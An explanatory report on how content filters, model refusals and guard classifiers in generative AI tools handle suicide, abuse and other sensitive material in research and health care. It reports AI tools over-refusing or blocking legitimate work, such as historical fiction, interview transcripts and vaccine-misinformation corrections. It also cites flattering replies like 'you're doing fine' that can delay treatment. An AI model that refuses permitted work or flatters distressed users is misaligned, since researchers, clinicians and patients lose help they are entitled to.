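# Filtering harmful and triggering content in generative AI tools for research and health care

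## What these tools are and where filters affect them

Generative AI tools are computer programs that produce new text, images or other material in response to a request. The best known of those that work mainly with text are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies fit such tools with content filters, which check what a user sends or what the tool is about to send back, and can block, change or flag it. The filters are meant to stop abusive, dangerous or distressing content. This is difficult in research and health care because researchers, clinicians and patients often have to discuss suicide, abuse, violence, drugs and sex, and they use many of the same words as the people the filters are meant to stop.

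### Models, prompts and outputs

The text comes from a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by running the model over an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjusting them so that it better predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. To write a reply, the program calculates a probability for every token that could follow the text so far, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end and repeats the process. A model trained only in this way would just continue documents, so developers train it further with examples and ratings of good replies until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. A reply in which the model itself declines to engage is called a refusal. A refusal can look identical to a block by a separate filter to the user, but the two have different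 causes and remedies.

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, and the output is what it writes. Besides the user's question, the prompt usually includes the earlier part of the conversation, any attached documents, and standing instructions from whoever built the tool. If a researcher pastes in a forty-page interview transcript that describes a rape and asks for a summary, the whole transcript, including that description, becomes part of the prompt. Nothing in the text proves that the sender is a researcher with ethical approval.

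Generative tools need checks on both the user's instruction and the tool's reply, while message board moderators check only what users post. The University of Chicago makes this point in its account of a study by Lan Gao and colleagues, who reviewed the public policies of 14 popular tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation. Users generally reported that the tools stopped plainly malicious material, such as explicit imagery and scams. They also complained that the tools blocked violence in historical fiction and that identical requests went through one time and failed the next. The posts cannot show how often this happens, since people tend to post when something has annoyed them, but they leave little doubt that filters block some legitimate writing. Filters could also block a veteran's account of a battle, since its vocabulary can be similar to that of a novelist's battle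 scene.

### An app, an API or the institution's own computers

Most people use a model through a consumer app such as ChatGPT. The company that runs the app controls the model, the standing instructions, the filters and what happens after a filter is triggered. It can also add features to the app that are not part of the model. For instance, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can draw on in a later conversation when a serious risk comes up. OpenAI announced these for ChatGPT and did not say whether people who use the same models outside the app get them.

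Software outside the app usually reaches a model through an API, a programming interface for sending prompts and receiving outputs. A hospital, software supplier or research team writes its own program to use the API, with its own standing instructions and possibly its own filters in addition to any the model's provider applies. The clinician may see only the supplier's product. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a family doctor in Miles City, Montana, who drafts her visit notes with Oracle Clinical Assist, which relies on OpenAI's models. If a sentence about a patient's drug use were missing from a note in a tool built this way, the doctor would have trouble telling whether the model or a filter had left it out, and whose filter it was. API traffic is large. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its own API while it was promoting its GPT-5.4 model.

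An institution can also run a model itself. Some developers publish their models' weights, the adjustable numbers described above, and a university or hospital can download them and keep the whole process on its own computers. The main attraction is privacy, because cloud services may store research data elsewhere or reuse it for training, which can break researchers' promises to participants. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, 2026) gives the example of Vanderbilt University, whose "walled-garden" systems keep everything users type within the university's infrastructure.

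An institution that keeps its data in-house by running downloaded weights can choose its own separate filters or use none. The model will still tend to refuse certain requests, however, because that tendency comes from training and is part of the weights. The same model can therefore behave differently depending on how a person reaches it. A test of the ChatGPT app is weak evidence about a hospital's note-taking software, even when both use the same model.

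### What researchers use them for

The best-documented research use is the coding of interviews. Researchers attach short labels, or codes, to passages of a transcript ("fear of the police", "cost of treatment") and then group the codes into themes, which is slow. Gierbolini-Rivera reviewed 42 studies from 2024 and 2025 in which health researchers used generative tools for part of this work, and ChatGPT accounted for nearly two-thirds of the models they used. Several teams reported analyses up to 97% faster than human ones, but quality was uneven. Sakaguchi and colleagues, whose work with ChatGPT-4 the review cites, found more than 80% agreement with human analysts on descriptive themes but only about 30% on culturally nuanced ones. Across the 42 studies, the tools also did worse on emotionally complex material and occasionally made up quotations. Developers have since replaced many of these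 models, so the types of weakness matter more than the exact percentages.

Some of those weak spots lie where filters are most likely to act. In a study of women who have left violent partners, for example, a model has to process passages that may be explicit in order to apply the code "sexual violence". If its summary is vague, the model may have missed the meaning, or its training may steer it away from such detail. Researchers cannot tell which from an agreement score alone.

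A second use is extracting facts from patient records. Hospitals keep much of their patient information in free text, and a model can go through thousands of notes and fill in a table with one row per patient. In a study of overdoses, the table would need columns for which drug the patient took and whether the overdose was deliberate. Removing mentions of drugs and self-harm from the notes would remove the facts the study is meant to collect.

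Researchers can also have a model interview participants, asking questions and following up on the answers. If the participants are parents who have lost a child to suicide, the person typing is a bereaved parent rather than a trained analyst. A filter that interrupts halfway through an answer cuts off a conversation about the death that the researchers invited the parent to have. A mistaken block wastes the researcher's time or loses data, as in the other two uses, but it may also hurt the participant.

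### What clinicians and patients use them for

Clinicians use these tools mainly to write. An AI scribe drafts the visit note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. In an American Medical Association survey cited by OpenAI, 21% of US physicians were using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes in 2024, up eight percentage points from the year before. That figure is two years old and covers all kinds of AI, so it is probably a poor guide to current use. Some notes have to include sensitive content. A psychiatrist's note, for example, must record whether the patient has thought about suicide and whether there is a plan, and the next clinician to see the patient will rely on that record.

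Patients mostly use these tools to ask questions. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, found in June 2026 that 51% of US adults use AI chatbots. In its report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), which draws on the same survey, 34% of all adults (two-thirds of chatbot users) used them for at least one of eight health reasons. The most common reasons were practical, such as getting information quickly (28%) or making sense of lab results (20%). But 18% of adults had used a chatbot to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about. For example, a man may ask a chatbot whether his antidepressant is causing his loss of sexual function because he cannot face asking his doctor. If the tool will not discuss sexual function, he does not get an answer.

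OpenAI's own, larger counts also suggest that asking ChatGPT about health is common. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. The second figure comes from a product launch, and OpenAI did not explain there how it decides that a question is about health. Still, the figure is not implausible, since a third of American adults told Pew that they ask such questions.

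The remaining use is emotional support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had gone to it for comfort, advice on coping or other help with their mental health. The share was almost half among users in severe psychological distress, so the people most likely to raise dangerous subjects are also more likely than others to bring them to a chatbot. If a user writes that she no longer wants to be alive, any reply has to deal with suicide, even one that only gives her a helpline number.

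### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

The most widely repeated figure on this comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), published when GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week (about one in 670) have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages (one in 2,000) contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second definition is wider, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

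OpenAI gave no head count, but later writers often attribute one to it. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, cite OpenAI for a figure of roughly 1.2 million users a week. That is 0.15% of 800 million, about the size of the user base OpenAI was reporting around that time. Applying the same rate to 1.2 billion users would give 1.8 million, but this would be right only if the rate has held for a year, through several changes of model, and if OpenAI counts users the same way in both places. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer rate, and it warned that the first one might change materially as its methods improved. "More than a million people a week" is a fair reading of the evidence for late 2025, but anything more exact for late 2026 is guesswork.

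The estimate also comes from a detector, since nobody read every conversation. OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing such conversations and used a system to find them. The company acknowledged that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result substantially. To judge this figure, or any filter, a reader needs to know how often the detector flags content it shouldn't and how often it misses content it should flag.

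### Two errors and three measures

A filter can over-block, acting on content that should have gone through, or under-block, letting through content that it should have stopped or that needed a different answer. Suppose 100 messages reach a tool, 10 of them are harmful, and a filter flags 17.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 9 | 81 | 90 |
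| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall (sensitivity, in medical terms) is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate (one minus specificity) is the share of acceptable messages that it flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 8 out of 17, or 47%. The filter seems reasonable on the first two measures, yet more than half of its flags are mistakes, and precision would fall further if harmful messages were rarer. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in a footnote to its estimate: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

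How many false positives to tolerate depends on how bad each kind of error is, and people disagree about that. Bentley and colleagues, most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, built a scoring guide for chatbots that talk with people at risk of suicide. They rate missing signs of risk as "high potential for harm" and flagging a risk where there is none as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". That ordering seems right for a single conversation with a person who may be in danger. It is less clearly right when a researcher's data set has lost its passages on suicide, or when a patient concludes after a few needless warnings that the subject is forbidden and stops raising it. Scoring conversations one at a time would not detect either problem.

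The table's rows also depend on a definition of harmful content, which someone has to choose for a tool that novelists, nurses and frightened teenagers may all be using at once. Its columns depend on a way to detect such content from the text alone. The table does not cover what should follow a flag, and a chatbot can spot the danger and still respond badly. Bentley and colleagues score detection separately from whether the chatbot asks directly about safety, guides the user to human help, keeps the conversation supportive, and stays within the limits of what an AI should do. Specialists do not fully agree on what a good reply is, either. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge replies to people in serious distress, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time.

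## What makes content harmful, sensitive or triggering

People often confuse four kinds of content that filters look for. Toxic content is insulting, threatening or demeaning in tone. Harmful content is likely to contribute to injury, illness, death or lasting psychological damage, whatever its tone. Sensitive content is about a subject such as suicide, abuse or sex, whether or not it can harm anyone. Triggering content sets off acute distress, traumatic memories or harmful urges in a particular person.

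Content can be toxic, harmful, sensitive or triggering without being any of the other three. Someone who swears at a chatbot over a spreadsheet error is writing toxic language, but the subject isn't sensitive and nobody is harmed. A courteous reply that gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill a patient. A table of suicide rates by country is sensitive, but usually not toxic, harmful or triggering. A bread recipe can be triggering for a man whose father used to beat him in the kitchen. In practice the four often overlap. A survivor's interview may quote the slurs her attacker used, and advice on taking drugs less dangerously covers a sensitive subject to prevent harm.

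Some researchers define these categories differently. *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues, 2024) counts online content as harmful if it has a negative emotional, psychological or physical effect on people, which makes all triggering content harmful too. That definition is reasonable for the paper's purpose of helping readers of fiction choose what to read. It would be a poor rule for a filter that blocks content, since almost any text about illness or death upsets someone.

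### Three hard cases

Whether a suicide note is harmful depends on who reads it and where, as well as on its words. Park, Baik and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, point out that earlier work on detecting suicide content online mostly estimated the danger to the author and ignored the danger to people who came across the post. A filter that scores the writer's risk would give a note in a research archive the highest possible score, although the writer is dead and the text can now affect only its readers. An analyst comparing two hundred such notes may find the work distressing, but is not the kind of reader suicide prevention is meant to protect. The same note could do real damage on a forum for people in crisis if the method were left in.

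A recovery memoir may state the author's lowest body weight. One reader may take the memoir as proof that people get better, while another who is still ill may take the number as a target. In *Engaging Young People With Mental Health Needs*, a qualitative interview study, a participant recovering from an eating disorder described a similar risk. If other members had named the websites that had caused them trouble, the participant said, "if I was worse, I probably would have looked them up." The danger depends on how ill the reader is at the time, which the memoir's author cannot know.

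A calm, polite reply that encourages self-harm contains no insult or threat, so a filter built to catch abuse would let it through. Its kind tone probably makes it more dangerous, because a lonely person has more reason to trust it. Milder versions are easy to miss. One of the psychiatrists interviewed for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gave the example of a reply that tells the user "you're doing fine". Such a reply might feel supportive at the time but delay treatment for years.

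### Why triggering depends on the reader

A trigger does not have to resemble the event it recalls. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* lists sounds, sights, smells and thoughts among the things that can make people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) feel that a trauma is happening again. A person's triggers depend on what they have lived through.

Wiegmann and colleagues measured how much people disagree about which passages need a warning, even among passages likely to need one. They collected 4,135 five-sentence passages from fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing characters, by searching for words linked to one of eight themes, such as death, abduction or racism. They asked three people to judge each passage while imagining a reader who had suffered through such an experience and wanted a warning first. At least one judge thought a warning was needed for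 1,901 passages, but all three did for only 353. Agreement averaged 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the violence passages, one judge asked for a warning 9% of the time and the other two 25%.

All these judges imagined roughly the same reader. Real readers presumably differ more, so a label can indicate at most that many people with a certain history would react badly to a text, not that the text is triggering or safe for everyone.

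The way researchers count votes also changes what a filter learns. The share of passages that need a warning falls from 46% if one vote is enough to 23% if two are required. Wiegmann and colleagues recommend the one-vote rule for assigning warnings, where recall matters most, and the stricter rule for moderation, where precision matters most. The models they tested in 2024 were less accurate on passages that had divided the judges. Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, correctly classified only 30% of the passages with a single vote, compared with at least 70% of the rest.

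### What trigger warnings do

Nobody can predict whom a text will trigger, so many teachers and websites put a warning before it and let readers decide whether to continue. A chatbot could do the same. This would be the mildest form of filtering, so it matters whether warnings work.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled twelve experimental studies of trigger warnings. Warnings had no effect on how people felt after seeing the material, but they did make people more anxious beforehand. Life in Mind, an Australian suicide-prevention service, reports the effect sizes in its summary of the 2022 preprint, also titled *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. Anxiety before viewing rose by 0.43 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.77), and distress afterwards changed by 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10), where 0.2 is conventionally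 small and 0.5 medium. The finding on anxiety came from five studies and the finding on distress from nine, according to *Caution*, an account of the work by its publisher, the Association for Psychological Science.

Warnings either made no difference to whether people looked at the material or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to look. Bridgland acknowledged in PsyPost's *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution* that taking part in a laboratory study is "inherently coercive", since participants may feel that they ought to look. Her team therefore asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a diary for a week. According to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), nearly 90% of those who saw a warning looked anyway, usually out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to turn away than anyone else.

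The Mental Elf, a British site that appraises mental health research, objects that studies have defined and measured warnings so differently that their results are hard to compare. The experiments also looked at single occasions, so they could have missed small effects that build up over time. Many of the people warnings are meant for say they want them. In *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, a national survey, young people and people with personal experience of self-harm or suicide found content warnings more helpful than other respondents did. *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) found that 83% of 198 German students wanted a warning before upsetting material, even though 60% expected warnings to make them feel worse beforehand.

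These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments mostly measure distress, while many people want warnings so they can choose whether to look. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* said, "I scroll past I try not to set myself back by triggering content." If one reader in ten turns back at a warning, average distress barely changes, though the warning may matter a good deal to that reader. The diary study gives no sign that the people who turned back were the vulnerable ones. Bridgland still uses warnings in her own classes, and tells students that the warnings will not change how they react. A chatbot's designers could reasonably do the same, but they should not count a warning as protection for someone in danger.

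### Safe messaging and the Korean grades

Guidance on safe messaging covers how to discuss suicide and does not recommend avoiding the subject. The World Health Organization advises journalists to leave out the method and location, avoid presenting suicide as a solution to problems, and tell readers where to find help. Crisis workers raise the subject themselves. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a method called QPR (question, persuade, refer), in which a trained volunteer asks directly whether the person is thinking of self-harm. A filter that blocked every mention of suicide would also block that question and many notices that give a helpline number.

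Neither journalism guidance nor clinical guidelines fit a chatbot exactly. Journalists write for thousands of strangers, whereas a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just described their situation. Jafari and colleagues observe that clinical guidelines were written for clinicians who follow a patient over time and include no rules for judging a single reply.

In South Korea, where spreading material that induces suicide has been illegal since 2019, Park and colleagues designed a five-grade scale for how harmful public posts are to readers. A human moderator checks any post that a model places in the top three grades.

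| Grade | What it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Actively encourages or assists suicide | Report to the police and to the site |
| Harmful | Legal, but clearly induces suicide or self-harm in the general public | Ask the site to remove it |
| Potentially harmful | May trigger some readers, while leaving others unaffected or even helping them | Ask for removal if the moderator finds it severe |
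| Harmless | Helps prevent suicide or gives neutral information | No action |
| Non-suicide | Unrelated to suicide | No action |

The middle grade is for content that readers disagree about. The memoir would belong there if the scheme covered eating disorders. The suicide note could fall into almost any of the upper four grades, depending on what it said and where it appeared, so the scheme also uses earlier posts in the thread and details such as the view count.

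To build a test set, the researchers collected 43,244 posts, used GPT models to select a varied sample, and had clinicians grade it. They kept the final set to 452 posts, partly because reading them was stressful for the clinicians. Two clinicians graded each post independently, and a third helped settle disputes. Their agreement reached 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that allows for chance, which is high for material like this. They had also met after each round to revise the instructions, which grew to 25 subcategories, so the figure partly reflects how well they had learned to apply the same rules, which is the purpose of a grading scheme.

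Models also needed detailed definitions. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 only the names of the grades, its recall for illegal and harmful posts was 66%; with full descriptions of the grades and subcategories, it was 87%. GPT-4 did better overall, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 77 out of 100 for picking out illegal and harmful posts and 66 for illegal posts alone. Both models are now old, and the benefit of detailed instructions will probably last longer than the scores. In a separate test of posts with pictures, Park and colleagues found that showing the pictures to GPT-4 Turbo led it to overrate posts in the middle grade as harmful. A moderator can correct such mistakes in their system, but a chatbot that answers within seconds has no one to check its decisions.

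### Whether to filter whatever might trigger someone

Extending the case against harmful suicide content to everything potentially triggering assumes that exposure does lasting harm, that a system can predict which content will cause it, and that removing that content does less harm than leaving it in. If all three assumptions hold, filters should remove such content.

The evidence of lasting harm is uneven. Park and colleagues cite research in which three-quarters of young adults who had attempted suicide reported using the internet for reasons related to suicide or self-harm. But people who are already suicidal look for such material, so we cannot conclude from this figure that the material made them suicidal. The researchers list a comparison between people who have and have not attempted suicide as future work. Still, it seems right that a description of a method can be dangerous without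 creating the wish to die, since it may help someone act on a wish they already have. The claim that content can cause lasting harm is therefore fairly secure for descriptions of suicide methods and encouragement of suicide.

The premise is much weaker for reminders of trauma. A blog post from Heterodox Academy, a US group that campaigns for open debate in universities, argues that avoiding triggers makes PTSD worse and that treatment has patients confront them. But patients in treatment choose to do this with a therapist present, while chatbot users may not have chosen the exposure and may have no therapist with them. That is a reason to warn users and give them a choice, but it is far from a sufficient reason to remove the content.

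Foreseeing harm is difficult even for specialists. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgement of suicide risk was only marginally better than chance. A filter, however, only has to recognise content that raises the risk across many readers, not predict which of them will die. This works for instructions and encouragement, which are dangerous to many people for the same reason, but not for the bread recipe. A chatbot has an advantage over a book because users may tell it about themselves, but most AI systems have no access to their history of suicide attempts and self-harm, the strongest predictors of suicide.

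Removing content can also cause harm, which people who worry about exposure tend to discount. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis may itself harm them. Interviewees in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* accepted that platforms should hide pictures of fresh wounds, but thought that hiding healed scars could add to the stigma. Some knew of accounts whose posts about recovery had repeatedly been removed. Jafari and colleagues argue that people who cannot easily reach a professional lose most when a tool breaks off a supportive exchange.

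A defender of filtering can reply that the filter should remove only the dangerous detail. The memoir still makes sense without its numbers, and a conversation about suicide can continue without mentioning methods. This narrower argument supports removing methods, encouragement and a few details such as target weights, while leaving alone the far larger body of text that might upset somebody. It is convincing for a public-facing tool, but not for a research archive, where researchers may need those details as data.

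### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Even with a narrow rule, people must judge borderline replies, and developers often ask clinicians to do it. Jafari and colleagues tested whether clinicians agree on such judgements. They wrote mental health messages that varied in severity and in how directly the imagined user described the problem. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 of them. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated all 360 replies separately, without knowing which model had written each one. They used eight five-point scales, two on potential harm and six on qualities such as correctness, empathy and clarity about the limits of an AI.

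The main measure was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. Researchers usually call anything under 0.40 poor. Across the eight scales, the correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. With all the ratings pooled, it was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from the raters and measurement error. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled figure to 0.525, which is still only rated "fair".

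Ratings differed most for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where they were about 0.60 points from the average of the three. They differed least for ADHD, at 0.46 points. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically reliable but is only about a seventh of a point, so "highest disagreement on the most dangerous subjects" is accurate but easy to overstate.

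Jafari and colleagues call the disagreement systematic and grounded in different clinical outlooks. Their best evidence is the boundaries scale, on which psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. Random error would not produce this pattern. According to the interviews, C gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More practice would not have removed the difference, because both understood the scale but wanted different things from the tool. In the interviews, the ratings were also linked to broader outlooks. A looked first for danger, B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and C stressed culture and context.

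Co-author Nina Vasan calls this "structural" in *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The article reports that when the team polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, their ratings of safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly. This makes it unlikely that the three original raters were simply an unusual group, although a poll of a conference audience is an imprecise measure.

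The case is weaker on the other scales. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the effect of the outlook cannot be separated from that of the person. Each rated every reply once, so their consistency with themselves is unknown. The paper also interprets C's high scores on the harm scales as a sign that C saw more danger, but in its printed rubric 5 is the safest mark. By that rubric, C found the replies the least dangerous of the three psychiatrists while judging their quality most harshly, which conflicts with the paper's description of C as consistently strict. All three averaged near 4 or above on both harm scales. When most replies are rated near the safe end, there are few real differences for raters to agree about, and an intraclass correlation comes out low for that reason alone.

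A filter often needs only a yes or a no. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) comes closer to this by grouping three experts' ratings of 267 AI replies into inadequate (1 or 2) and adequate (3 to 5). The same split might well hide much of the disagreement on the Stanford harm scales, since a 4 and a 5 would count as the same answer. It would not hide the disagreement on boundaries, because C's 2s and A's 4s would still fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

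Averaging those two marks gives a 3, which on the Stanford rubric describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive, but neither psychiatrist thought that. If a developer averaged thousands of such labels to train a guard model, a separate language model that labels text as safe or unsafe under a written list of categories, the model would enforce a standard that no clinician had proposed. Adding raters would make the average more stable, but it still wouldn't represent anyone's view. Some disagreement is easier to correct. If one rater is always half a point stricter, a developer can subtract the half point. But C's marks are nearly all 2s, so no adjustment can turn them into a useful ranking of the replies.

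Jafari and colleagues propose that developers publish how much their raters agreed, ask raters to state their outlook in advance, and keep the ratings separate by outlook. They also suggest using disagreement as a signal to send a case to a human or make the system more cautious. Sending cases to a human resembles the Korean middle grade and has the same practical problem, because the chatbot's user is waiting for a reply. Making the system more cautious is less safe than it sounds, because it would produce more of the replies Psychiatrist B complained about, "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat", most often in conversations about suicide and psychosis, where experts disagree most.

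## How a filter scores text and where it sits

A message to a chatbot can go through up to five checks: a filter on the prompt, the model's trained behaviour, a filter on the output, features of the app, and a review afterwards. Suppose a woman writes that she has barely eaten since her brother's suicide and sometimes wishes she would not wake up. Depending on which check acts, she may see an error, a polite refusal, half a reply, a helpline banner or an ordinary answer.

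### What the user sees at each layer

An input filter checks the woman's message before the model starts to write. On Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that offers OpenAI's models among others, a blocked prompt produces error code 400 instead of a reply, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The error goes to the program that sent the prompt. She may then see a helpline number, "something went wrong" or a blank screen, depending on what the program's developer planned for.

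Developers do not always expect the error. Rota's *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (May 2026) describes a voice assistant that answers patients' questions about vaccination from public-health documents. General questions about vaccine safety went through, but questions about whether vaccines cause autism returned 400 errors, so the model could not correct the claim. A moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that such false alarms happen occasionally. This is one developer's account, and the cause is unclear because vaccine misinformation is not one of the four kinds of harmful content that Azure's main filter covers.

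If the message passes the input filter, the model writes a reply, and its training may lead it to refuse. The woman then sees ordinary sentences, perhaps an apology and a suggestion that she talk to someone. The program receives a successful response, so a hospital's error log would not record a problem.

Nobody has a full written list of what a model will refuse, and asking the model is a poor way to find out. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, prompted four models for their policy on each of 45 categories of harm, then tested their behaviour. All four gave the same type of rule (for example, "always refuse" or "refuse unless there is a good reason") in only five categories. Their behaviour matched their stated rules about 25% of the time for Llama-3.3-70B and 80% for o4-mini, with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4.1 in between. Even o4-mini gave no usable rule for 13 categories.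 Newer models may do better.

An output filter checks the model's reply. On Azure, if the program waits for the whole reply, a blocked reply usually comes back empty. If the program displays the text as the model produces it, the text stops partway through. In both cases Azure still returns a success code, and only a field called "finish_reason" shows that the filter acted. Software that ignores this field could save half a visit note as if it were complete, or leave a gap in a researcher's data set without warning.

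Azure also lets requests through unfiltered if the filter fails or takes too long, and adds an error message to the response. Letting them through keeps the service running, which matters in a hospital, but a clinic that relies on the filter to protect patients has to check for that message as well.

Consumer apps add features of their own. Saltz and Leibowicz compared companies' public documents in February 2026 and found that Claude's app used a classifier for suicide and self-harm that brought up a crisis banner. If a prompt seemed very likely to concern self-harm, Gemini sent the user to crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. ChatGPT offered helplines and "grounding exercises", which direct a distressed person's attention to their surroundings. Meta let developers who used its Llama models decide whether to add banners or blocks.

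These features can make products built on similar models look quite different. *The Goldilocks Zone*, a study published in January 2025, put 30 suicide-related queries to several tools. ChatGPT displayed 17 notices that a query might violate its policies, while an institution's own version of GPT-4 displayed none. Neither gave a hotline number, but Gemini gave one in 29 of its 30 replies. The companies have since changed these products, so the counts are mainly of historical interest.

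The last check happens after the conversation, and the woman would probably not notice it. Some companies may pass signs of imminent danger to human reviewers. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that then alerted the police about a risk of self-harm or connected the user directly with a person. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Providers also look for misuse. Microsoft monitors Azure for activity that may break its terms, and OpenAI suggests that developers use its moderation results to identify accounts that submit flagged content. A researcher who uploads hundreds of violent transcripts could conceivably attract attention.

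Many filters judge one message at a time. Azure's harm filters check only the latest user message in a chat, according to Microsoft's setup guide. If the woman mentions her brother's death in one message and says goodbye twenty messages later, neither message may look dangerous on its own. The model does receive the earlier conversation, but Saltz and Leibowicz report that OpenAI found its safeguards became less reliable as conversations grew longer.

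### From word lists to written policies

The oldest way to detect unwanted text is to compare it with a list of forbidden words and phrases. The output is either a match or no match, and the method needs no training data because a person writes the list. Word lists fail because they ignore meaning. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) give the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. They also tested a list of stock phrases for recognising when a chatbot had refused, which had an F1 score of 71 out of 100, compared with 98 for GPT-4. But lists are fast and predictable. Azure customers can add their own or switch on a ready-made one for profanity.

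Toxicity classifiers learn from examples instead. The best known is Perspective API, which Google released in 2017 and which was handling about 500 million requests a day by 2021, according to OODA Loop. It scores a comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity and related qualities such as insults and threats. Its training data consists of internet comments that people rated from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and may drive people out of a discussion, as quoted by Discourse, which makes forum software. That definition suits a newspaper's comment section but not a clinic, where text can quote abuse harmlessly or give dangerous advice politely.

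Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. Researchers who have used Perspective's scores to measure toxicity will not be able to rerun their analyses in 2027.

Moderation services cover more kinds of harm and score each separately. OpenAI's free service takes text and images and returns a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Three of the categories concern self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, statements of intent, and instructions. Developers can now request the scores together with a model's reply. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) describes the model behind the service, which dates from September 2024 and was trained on public data,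 anonymised real use, expert labels and synthetic examples.

OpenAI reports accuracy as the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how precise a classifier remains as its threshold is lowered to catch more harmful items. A perfect classifier scores 1. OpenAI's model scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.841 for self-harm in general, but only 0.673 for self-harm instructions, where a miss could be especially dangerous. Comparisons between these categories are rough because rarer categories tend to score lower on this measure.

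The service's typical error is to flag text that discusses harm without causing it. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it mentions the harmful subject, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block. It also plans to keep upgrading the model, so a threshold that works now may need adjusting later.

Guard models can classify the reply as well as the prompt. Meta's Llama Guard labels text as safe or unsafe and names the category of harm, such as suicide and self-harm. Rao and colleagues' WildGuard checks whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. It can therefore distinguish a refusal from a harmless answer, which a safety label alone cannot do.

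WildGuard's 86,759 training items include synthetic prompts and replies, real conversations, and prompts that people wrote for earlier safety data sets. GPT-4 checked the labels on the synthetic replies. When people reviewed 500 of these items, their majority vote agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of judgements about prompts but 82% of those about replies. People also disagreed with each other about whether replies were harmful. On a separate test set, their agreement was only 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. Some of a guard model's apparent errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as harmful.

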